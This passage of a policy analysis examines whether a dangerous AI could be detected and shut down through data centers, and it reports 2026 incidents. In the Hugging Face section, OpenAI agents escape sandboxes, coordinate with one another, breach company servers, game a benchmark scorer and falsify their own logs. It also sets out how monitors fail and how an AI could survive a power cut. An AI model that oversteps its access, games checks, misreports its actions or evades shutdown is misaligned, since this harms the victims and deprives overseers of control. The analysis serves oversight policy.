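Central control works only while the developer and its partners hold the only copies. Within a day of the suspension, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. aicentral (2026), in *Investor and Informant*, pointed out that no government order can withdraw such a model. Z.ai released it under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and share the files, and the company has no key or account through which it could cut off users.

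Z.ai can't repair those copies either. Anthropic added its new filter in one place, and every customer had it when service returned. If someone found a serious flaw in GLM-5.2's safeguards, Z.ai could publish a better version, but people who preferred the old one could keep it. Leading open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months, so withdrawing a closed model today may help for only a few months before a similar model is released that no one can withdraw.

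Authorities could still greatly reduce the use of an open-weight model. Few users own a server that can run a model of that size, so many pay a hosting company to run it, and a government could order the hosts in its own country to stop. Hugging Face and similar sites could delete the download pages. These steps would work against ordinary customers but would do little about someone who already had the files and an eight-chip server, or about hosts in countries that ignored the order.

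The suspension gave customers a reason to move out of reach of central control. In *Total Recall*, the consultancy Forrester advised companies to prepare substitute models, look at suppliers in other countries and keep exploring ways to run models on their own machines. Companies that follow this advice will be better protected against the next sudden order, but the copies they run will be harder for any developer or government to find and switch off.

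## Noticing the danger and deciding to act

Step 5 of the data-center argument is that people would notice a dangerous AI and decide to act in time. Anthropic was ordered to withdraw Claude Fable 5 only after Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak and Amazon's chief executive took it to the White House. Several times in 2026, AI agents got into other organizations' systems without permission, and these incidents provide a partial test of step 5. The developers could have stopped the agents at any moment, because the agents ran on computing the developers owned or rented, but for most of that time the developers didn't know about the intrusions.

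### Unauthorized access by AI agents in 2026

| What happened | Began | Developer knew | Outsiders told | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during misconfigured security tests | April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic had halted external hacking tests by August 31 |
| An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 (government), September 24 (public) | Nobody intervened |
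| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 (Hugging Face), July 21 (public) | Many agents stopped on July 12 for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 |
| An OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training and questioned an outside chatbot | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI stopped the training run |

The dates of Anthropic's break-ins come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the dates of the September training run come from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

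OpenAI caught the September agent within five days, much faster than it caught the agents in June and July. This fits with the closer monitoring it had introduced by then, although questioning a chatbot is a much smaller offense than breaking into a company.

The table leaves out break-ins that nobody has noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare case only because it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that review covered billions of test and training runs.

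### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the models' full abilities.

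About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so agents with no legitimate way to succeed kept looking for other ways.

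The sandboxes could reach one shared service, which OpenAI ran so agents could install software. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service that let them send requests to the internet. They also noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages. Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

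Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information. They held off on submitting it because the benchmark's published description led them to expect a scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include.

METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its first public account, OpenAI had said they were looking for the test solutions.

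On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it extracted secrets from one of the company's servers, and by the afternoon agents were running commands there. About 700 agents joined in. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

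Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why but suspects an outside process killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the stoppage was not a response to it. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security signals, had flagged the intrusion, and on July 13 the company shut out the remaining agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline that covers about 17,600 actions and ends that afternoon.

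When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The company had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack code. Its staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

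OpenAI got in touch the next day, as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about unusual use of credentials led its staff to investigate their own research network. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it already had, which is how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

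The models ran on OpenAI's systems throughout. The agents also sent commands from a sandbox that someone else had rented from Modal, a cloud company, but they didn't need to run a copy of the model there. An inspector with a complete list of the world's data centers would have had no reason to suspect anything, because the accelerators were doing their usual work.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed or misjudged

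Agents had been misusing the shared service for months before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12, when one left a note asking for a missing file. OpenAI had at least three chances to recognize the problem before July 11.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | In July, the leaders handling a related outage still didn't know how significant the message board was |
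| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| July 5 | The shared service had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 |

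The June 27 warning is the worst of these for step 5, because the detection worked. The alert came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator control of the shared service, and the responders correctly identified the cause. The timing condition treats a decision as a delay of a certain length. Here people decided quickly, but because they decided to do nothing, the delay lasted until the next warning. Stopping that run wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack, which came from tests that OpenAI launched on July 7, but taking the behavior more seriously might have kept OpenAI from restarting the tests so soon.

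OpenAI has since extended a system that reads the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and pages staff when it finds something alarming. OpenAI estimates that it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. With the company's new 30-minute limit for responders, that would have left enough time to act. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior after seeing the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how much warning they would give of the next one. In July, OpenAI had similar monitors running on much of its other work but hadn't applied them to these tests.

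The agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt service just after midnight on July 8, and OpenAI's alert came 11 days later, on July 19. That delay was long enough to copy a terabyte even over a slow home connection, and far longer than the 12 hours or so that an AI with a decent connection might need to set itself up elsewhere. The incident doesn't show that these agents could have stolen a model, because they were trying to pass a test and had only a roundabout route to the internet.

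### The Medicare break-in

OpenAI took 55 days to record that its agent had broken into an Australian government statistics portal, and another 29 to tell Australia. In June, it had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then tried the portal, which is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block and read internal files.

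Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The government's systems hadn't noticed the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why.

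According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The company emailed its notice to Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened it about 36 hours later and began checking the claim after the weekend. Government documents released in November show that the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

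Speed did not matter in this case, because the agent had finished months earlier. But the nine days passed after OpenAI had identified the cause, admitted responsibility and offered a briefing. If a developer lost control of a dangerous AI that was still running, the government would be the last resort and would need to hear about it within hours.

### Why people hesitate

Early evidence is usually ambiguous. On July 19, OpenAI's staff had an alert about credentials but no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation into why agents misbehaved could take weeks or months. Anyone who wants to act in time must therefore act before understanding the cause.

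False alarms make this harder. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a problem in all current frontier models, and most of it is harmless, such as looking up an answer on a public website. If a monitor checked a million agent runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would face 1,000 false alarms a day. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 500 hours, a full day's work for 63 people. A developer can make the monitor less sensitive or, as OpenAI does, page people only for the most serious alerts, but either choice raises the chance of missing a real attack.

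Money matters more when the model is a product. A developer that earned $50 billion a year from its models, to take a round number, would lose about $137 million for each day it turned them off. Someone weighing only costs and benefits would order a shutdown if

probability that the danger is real × harm avoided > cost of the shutdown

A three-day shutdown would cost this developer about $411 million. If the harm avoided were $100 billion, a shutdown would be worth it at a probability of about 0.4%. But the developer wouldn't bear all of that harm, and if it counted only $5 billion in damage to its own business, it would wait until the probability reached about 8%. Someone else with the power to order a shutdown, such as a regulator, should therefore be willing to act on weaker evidence than the developer would. Even a regulator would hesitate after several false alarms. This calculation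 also leaves out the revenue lost from customers who switch to a competitor and don't come back.

A shutdown would hurt customers too. A hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent cases can't easily return to its old methods in an afternoon. Investigators may also depend on AI. Hugging Face needed a language model to make sense of its logs. METR had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. Shutting down every suspect model would have prevented METR from doing the investigation in the time it had.

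Developers also worry about what their rivals will do during a pause. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. A two-week pause would use up about a ninth of the closed models' four-month lead over open-weight ones, and a four-month pause could eliminate it. The pressure to keep going is weaker if a danger is obvious enough to frighten every developer at once, but the early signs of a problem at one company often appear only in its own logs.

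An AI could also slow the decision by hiding evidence. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions. About 7% falsified some entries, so that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI concluded that no attempt it had seen affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's findings, since METR found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

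The agents did not alter their chain of thought, and many discussed their cheating openly in it. METR saw no sign that they were trying to deceive humans rather than the scorer. Monitoring written reasoning works because of that openness, and it would work much less well on a model that had learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning.

Nobody has reported an agent talking a person out of a shutdown. The closest reported cases from 2026 involve agents persuading other agents. Some acted as recruiters and pressed agents that were running out of computing budget to take risks for the group. Their success is weak evidence of whether people would give in, because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents.

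Governments can rehearse these decisions. RAND, an American research institute, ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times with a simulated committee of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security. Such exercises are a good way to learn which facts officials would ask for first, but poor evidence of whether they would accept the consequences of a shutdown, because participants don't lose revenue or an election by choosing one. Proposed laws on emergency shutdowns would specify who may order one, but not how sure that person must be.

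### Reasons to expect people to act

Supporters of the data-center argument can point out that every break-in in the table ended, and that none left an AI in lasting control of anything. Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, stopped an attack by hundreds of agents over a weekend. Large attacks also leave many traces. The agents' traffic crashed OpenAI's software service a week before the attack, and a larger group would have left more traces.

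The agents weren't trying to take power either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as fairly cautious. An AI that did want power would presumably do more damage once inside, and it would have more reason to hide. The agents in July made little effort to hide from human staff, yet they went unnoticed at OpenAI for days.

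OpenAI also argues that the conditions were unusual. In its later experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside computers when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That result applies to the products OpenAI sells, but developers will keep testing dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, because that is the only way to measure them.

OpenAI's response afterwards is the best evidence that developers would make sacrifices to stop a danger. It locked away the research model's weights and by July 25 had stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the models it was preparing for release. Axios reported that this pause lasted two weeks.

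On August 26, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run, and it described the cost and delay to its research as significant. It restarted the run two days later. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

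These pauses are evidence against the claim that companies always put money first, but in July and August OpenAI gave up only research time while ChatGPT stayed online. Only a few of its staff used the research model, and no customer would have missed it. Fable 5 was the only product that a leading developer withdrew worldwide that summer, and that took a government order. No developer is yet known to have turned off its main source of income because of a warning that might be false.

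The pauses also came after the harm. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and one of the METR investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get. If later models are better at hiding, the next warning signs could be harder to recognize than the ones OpenAI overlooked in May and June. But companies that have been through one incident may react faster to the next, as OpenAI did in September.

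Even after OpenAI decided to stop the research model, it took time to find every copy. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was off, but on July 29 they found one more version still running.

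## Switching off a data center by technical and legal means

A government would find it harder to stop someone else's model than OpenAI did to stop its own. Step 6 of the data-center argument depends on a shutdown order reaching the right machines and on those machines then stopping.

### Six ways to stop a system

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses on a six-rung escalation ladder, from a developer watching its own agents to a utility cutting the power. They put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response, as it would also stop everything else in the building. The table follows their ladder. Its times come from the 2026 incidents where available and are otherwise rough estimates.

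| Rung | Who acts | How long it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | 30 minutes to judge an alert under OpenAI's new rule, but 11 days before the alert came in July 2026 | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| 2. Cutting credentials and network access voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | About 3.5 hours for Claude Fable 5 | The AI has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
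| 3. Stopping the model | Developer | Minutes for known copies, over a week to find the last version of OpenAI's research model | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Stopping the facility | Data center operator | Minutes to hours if the operator is willing, probably days if a court has to order it | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Forcing carriers to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, owner of the building | Untested, probably days | One connection stays open, or the legal power turns out not to apply |
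| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Minutes to open the switch, longer to get authority, then hours or days until backup power runs out | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable machines. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's name, collects payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer can't stop it, because the license controls what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no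 access to the machines.

The example is invented, but OpenAI's agents had already used credentials unknown to their developer and falsified some of their records.

Six separate responses give much less protection if a capable system can make them fail together, which Colgan and colleagues warn it would try to do. If each response failed a fifth of the time, independently of the others, all six would fail about once in 15,600 attempts. But if there is a 5% chance that the system completely fools the people in charge, the chance that all six fail is at least 5%, and improving any one of them barely changes it.

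The strongest argument for keeping a simple power switch outside the developer's control is that an AI that had taken over the company's network could cancel a software shutdown. It couldn't stop a utility worker from opening a breaker, so it would have to keep anyone from sending one.

### Pausing agents and canceling credentials

The developer's own tools are the easiest to use. OpenAI is planning automatic shutdown procedures that would remove people from the decision to pause, at least for severe problems.

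Whether to automate a shutdown depends on how much it stops. If a monitor wrongly paused one run in a thousand, the developer would lose 0.1% of its agents' work, a minor loss. Automatically taking a whole product offline at each severe alert would be far more disruptive, and anyone who learned how to trigger the alert could shut the product down. Automation therefore makes most sense for pausing single agents and test runs. An automatic pause would have helped on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a flagged run continue.

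An automatic switch works only when the monitor raises an alarm. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Twenty attacks got past it every time, and it caught only eight every time. If the monitoring had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack in each trial, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. The misses were therefore systematic, so running the same monitor more often wouldn't have caught those attacks. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired.

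Companies that only use AI agents can buy similar tools. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt order works even if the agent tries to evade it. A switch like this can block only the credentials that pass through it. For example, OpenAI could not cancel the Hugging Face credentials that its agents found, because only Hugging Face could do that.

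Cutting a building's internet connection would leave an AI running but keep it from sending out its weights or attacking anyone. A cooperative operator can unplug the cables or switch off the routers. Without the operator's help, officials would have to get every carrier that serves the building to disconnect it, and large data centers deliberately connect to several carriers by separate routes. One overlooked mobile modem running at 100 megabits a second could send out a terabyte in 22 hours.

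Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers to force a disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both. Section 706 of the Communications Act, for example, lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming war or the threat of war. Congress added that power in 1942 with telephone and telegraph lines in mind.

### Batteries, generators and gas turbines

Data center operators spend a lot of money to keep their computers running through power cuts. When the grid fails, batteries take over within milliseconds. Diesel generators start within a minute or so and supply power for as long as they have fuel. This is automatic, so an AI would keep running for the first minutes of a power cut without doing anything.

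Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Two disturbances in Northern Virginia fit that description. In July 2024, about 60 data centers dropped off the grid at once and switched to their own generators, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025). In February 2025, about 40 data centers, which together used as much power as a million homes, did the same after a fault on a high-voltage line, according to Awesome Capital's *Data center shutdowns spark grid stability fears* (2026). The 2024 figure on that page is roughly 70.

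The data centers' own protective equipment disconnected them from the grid because it detected voltage changes that could damage the computers. The computers kept running, as they would have if a government had cut the line.

How long a site can run on diesel depends on its size. Suppose a building with 10 megawatts of IT power uses 13 megawatts in total, including cooling. Diesel generators burn roughly 270 liters per megawatt-hour, so the building would need about 3,500 liters an hour. A store of 170,000 liters would last two days, and a single road tanker would add ten hours. Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts of IT power, would need more than 300,000 liters an hour, or about nine tankers every hour. Police could easily block a convoy like that, so diesel alone couldn't keep a site that large running for long.

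An AI that controlled a data center's management software could make the backup fuel last much longer by switching off machines it didn't need. One of the 77 racks in a 10-megawatt building could probably run for weeks on fuel meant to power the whole building for two days, and one rack may be enough to run 100 copies of a frontier model.

Some AI data centers have their own gas turbines because the local grid can't supply enough power. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* reports that xAI's Colossus site in Memphis uses gas turbines and batteries. Such turbines would keep running after the utility disconnected the site, so officials would also have to close the gas pipeline, which belongs to another company and falls under different rules.

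But backup power may be less dependable at AI sites than at ordinary ones. When thousands of chips train a model, they start and stop together, so a site's power demand can jump or fall within seconds. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and almost all said the physical stress was evident. Cranks had broken off small gas engines at some data centers, and one person said turbines at Colossus had developed cracks. The grid normally absorbs most of these swings in demand, so if a site lost it in the middle of a training run, the site's own generators might fail.

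Some of the largest sites have little backup power. When Microsoft opened an AI data center in Atlanta in late 2025, it said the local grid was reliable enough that the accelerators didn't need generators or an uninterruptible power supply. A training run can resume from its last saved state, so an outage delays the developer but does little other harm. Cutting grid power should therefore work well at such a site. It should work worst at ordinary commercial data centers that serve banks and hospitals, where an AI could also hide more easily.

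A cooperative operator has much better ways to shut down a data center than a utility does. Many computer rooms have an emergency button, meant mainly for fires, that cuts both grid and battery power. Operators can also turn off the cooling. A rack that draws 130 kilowatts produces as much heat as about 90 electric room heaters, so its chips shut themselves down within minutes when the coolant stops. Sending someone into the building is far more effective than cutting the line outside, if that person can get in and knows which racks to stop.

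Sudden shutdowns can also endanger the grid. Power plants have to match demand at every moment, so the grid briefly has too much power when a huge customer disconnects. After one of the Virginia disturbances, PJM, which operates the grid there, quickly reduced supply. WSJ's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) quotes Mike Bryson, a PJM executive, who said that the event caused concern but no emergency, and asked what would happen if the grid lost 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. In May 2026, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the American grid, issued a high-level warning about data centers (Roberts, *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, 2026).

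Colossus 2 and New Carlisle together draw about 2,000 megawatts for computing. Cutting off one such site should be manageable, but if a model runs at many sites, officials might have to cut off several at once. They would have to warn the grid operators and stagger the cuts, which would give the AI more time.

### Legal authority to cut the power

The larger obstacle is legal. If American officials decided tomorrow that they had to cut the power to a rogue AI, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law," Colgan and colleagues write. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer in this kind of emergency. Lawmakers never expected that events inside a computing facility could hurt people thousands of miles away and require an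 immediate response.

Utilities cut customers off for reasons connected with electricity. They can generally disconnect a customer who doesn't pay or whose wiring is dangerous. When demand threatens to exceed supply, grid operators can tell utilities to cut power to some customers as a last resort. The federal Energy Department has emergency powers under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, but it has generally used them to keep power flowing by letting power plants run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

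A 2025 Texas law requires very large new electricity customers, including data centers, to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected from the grid during a shortage. This partly solves the technical problem there of disconnecting a data center remotely, but the law covers only power shortages and does not address what the computers are doing.

If the companies won't act, Colgan and colleagues think the most realistic option is to go to court, with the power grid as a weak fallback. A federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, sometimes within hours, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Someone would first have to find out where the AI was running, name the right company and give the judge convincing evidence. Even when OpenAI itself reported the Medicare break-in, nobody opened its notice for about 36 hours. Heatmap News notes that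 getting a court order could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere.

Clear legal authority matters most while officials still doubt whether they are justified in acting. In an obvious emergency, a president could send federal agents or soldiers to the data center and let lawyers argue about it afterwards. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization, and they limit their finding to more moderate cases. But the early hours of a catastrophe may look like a moderate case. OpenAI's first sign of the Hugging Face attack was an alert about credentials, which would not lead a president to send soldiers.

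### Export controls and the AI Kill Switch Act

The American government has already switched off a frontier model once, by applying export controls, which Congress meant for something else, to Claude Fable 5. The shutdown was partly an accident. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for deciding when to use it.

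In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu argues for the bill in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) on the grounds that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and did things that would be a felony if a human did them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would require developers to keep the ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off users, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down completely, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after an incident, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, gaining access to its own weights without permission, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage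 through unintended behavior. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry out the order and officials would check afterwards, so the government would have no switch of its own.

The bill would also let officials limit a shutdown's harm to customers by requiring the developer to move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This would make a shutdown easier to order, because a hospital that could fall back on last year's model would lose much less than one with no backup.

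In late November 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended on January 3, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If revenue were counted separately for each new model, the newest and most capable models would be exempt for months after release.

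The bill's other gaps matter more for the data-center argument. It covers only systems that companies offer to outsiders, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, mainly involved an unreleased model in a test, so both limits would probably have excluded it. Developers would also have 15 days to report an incident, and an AI with a good connection might copy itself elsewhere in far less time.

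The fines might not persuade a large company to comply. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. A developer that earned $137 million a day from its models would lose almost seven times as much by shutting down completely as by paying the maximum fine. Few companies would refuse on cost alone, though, because they would also face a court order, public anger and possibly other laws, which together would deter them much more than the fine.

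Critics have raised several objections to the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. He also expects companies to do only what the official standard requires instead of competing on safety. An article in CyberScoop argues that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. It also says that mandatory controls could create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit, and that the bill would deepen European fears that Washington could switch off American technology at will.

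Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what the order would cover and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues, by contrast, think current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Both criticisms fit the Kill Switch Act, which relies on the developer to carry out a shutdown and would have little effect in Colgan and colleagues' example, where the developer has no access to the machines.

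In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models with training costs above $100 million to be able to shut them down fully. The requirement would have covered only copies that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the European market, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission acts through investigations and formal requests, which take weeks or longer, and withdrawing a model from the European market wouldn't stop copies running in data centers outside Europe, such as those in Virginia.

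| Power | Who could use it | What they could order | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (in force) | US Commerce Department | A developer to cut off foreign users | American users and the developer's American staff keep access |
| Court order (in force) | A judge | A company to stop its machines or disconnect a customer | Needs a plaintiff, evidence and time |
| Section 202(c) (in force) | US Energy Department | Mainly power plants to run more | Exists for power shortages |
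| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | US Homeland Security Department | A developer to slow or shut down its model | Leaves out tests and models not offered to outsiders |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Copies outside the EU keep running |

### Chips that need permission to run

Every method so far requires someone to find the right machines and get an order to them. A chip could instead stop by default. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with authorization, according to Axios. A regulator or the manufacturer would issue a digitally signed license for a limited period. A secure part of the chip would check the signature, and when the license ran out, the chip would stop or slow down.

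The regulator would stop a rogue AI by not renewing the chips' licenses. This would work even if nobody knew which building the AI was in, as long as the regulator could tell which chips to exclude or was willing to stop all of them. Batteries and generators wouldn't help the AI, and it couldn't escape to other chips of the same kind unless it could get licenses for them.

How quickly the chips stop depends on how long each license lasts. With 30-day licenses that expire at random times, the average chip would stop after 15 days and the last one after 30. Daily licenses would cut the average to 12 hours, and hourly ones to 30 minutes. But shorter licenses make every data center more dependent on the system that issues them. If licenses were hourly, an hour-long fault in that system could stop every AI chip in the world, including those in hospitals.

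The signing key would also become extremely valuable. A thief who had it could license stolen chips, and someone who could block renewals could extort whole countries. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that such a scheme would cover, argued against it in 2025, saying that a built-in off switch would help hackers and hostile governments.

The risk that attackers will exploit an off switch is greatest when someone can trigger the switch remotely at any moment. A license that the customer loads from a file doesn't need a permanent connection to the chip, so it gives attackers fewer ways in, though they could still target the key used to sign licenses. Versions of the technology already exist, but the Center for a New American Security thinks engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also need to agree to put the mechanism in all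 leading chips, or buyers would choose chips without it.

Such a scheme would help only gradually, because the chips already in use have no license check. An AI could keep running on those for years, and open-weight models that fit on older hardware would barely be affected. Chip licenses could therefore make step 6 more reliable in the 2030s, but they offer little protection against a system that escapes before then.

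### Sabotage by another state

If neither a developer nor its government would switch off a dangerous system, another country might try. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the major powers are already close to a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival racing toward overwhelming AI power, or about to lose control of its AI, could sabotage the project. It might begin with spying, move on to hidden cyberattacks that ruin training runs or damage power and cooling equipment, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. Because each state would expect this, none would try to gain overwhelming AI power.

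Like the reassuring argument, the proposal relies on the fact that frontier AI needs large, visible buildings. Many critics think its main weakness is that rivals would struggle to tell when to act. A missile launch is obvious, but satellite images cannot show whether a training run has produced a dangerous model. OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer. A state might wait for proof and strike after the weights had been copied elsewhere, or act on suspicion and start a war over a harmless model.

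Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest ways to reduce these dangers, including clearer warnings about what would provoke an attack and building data centers far from cities. Supporters can also reply that deterrence needs only a credible threat, so rivals don't have to know exactly where the danger begins. Such a threat may discourage a government planning a race, but it doesn't deter an AI that has already escaped, and bombing a training campus wouldn't affect copies on servers in other countries.

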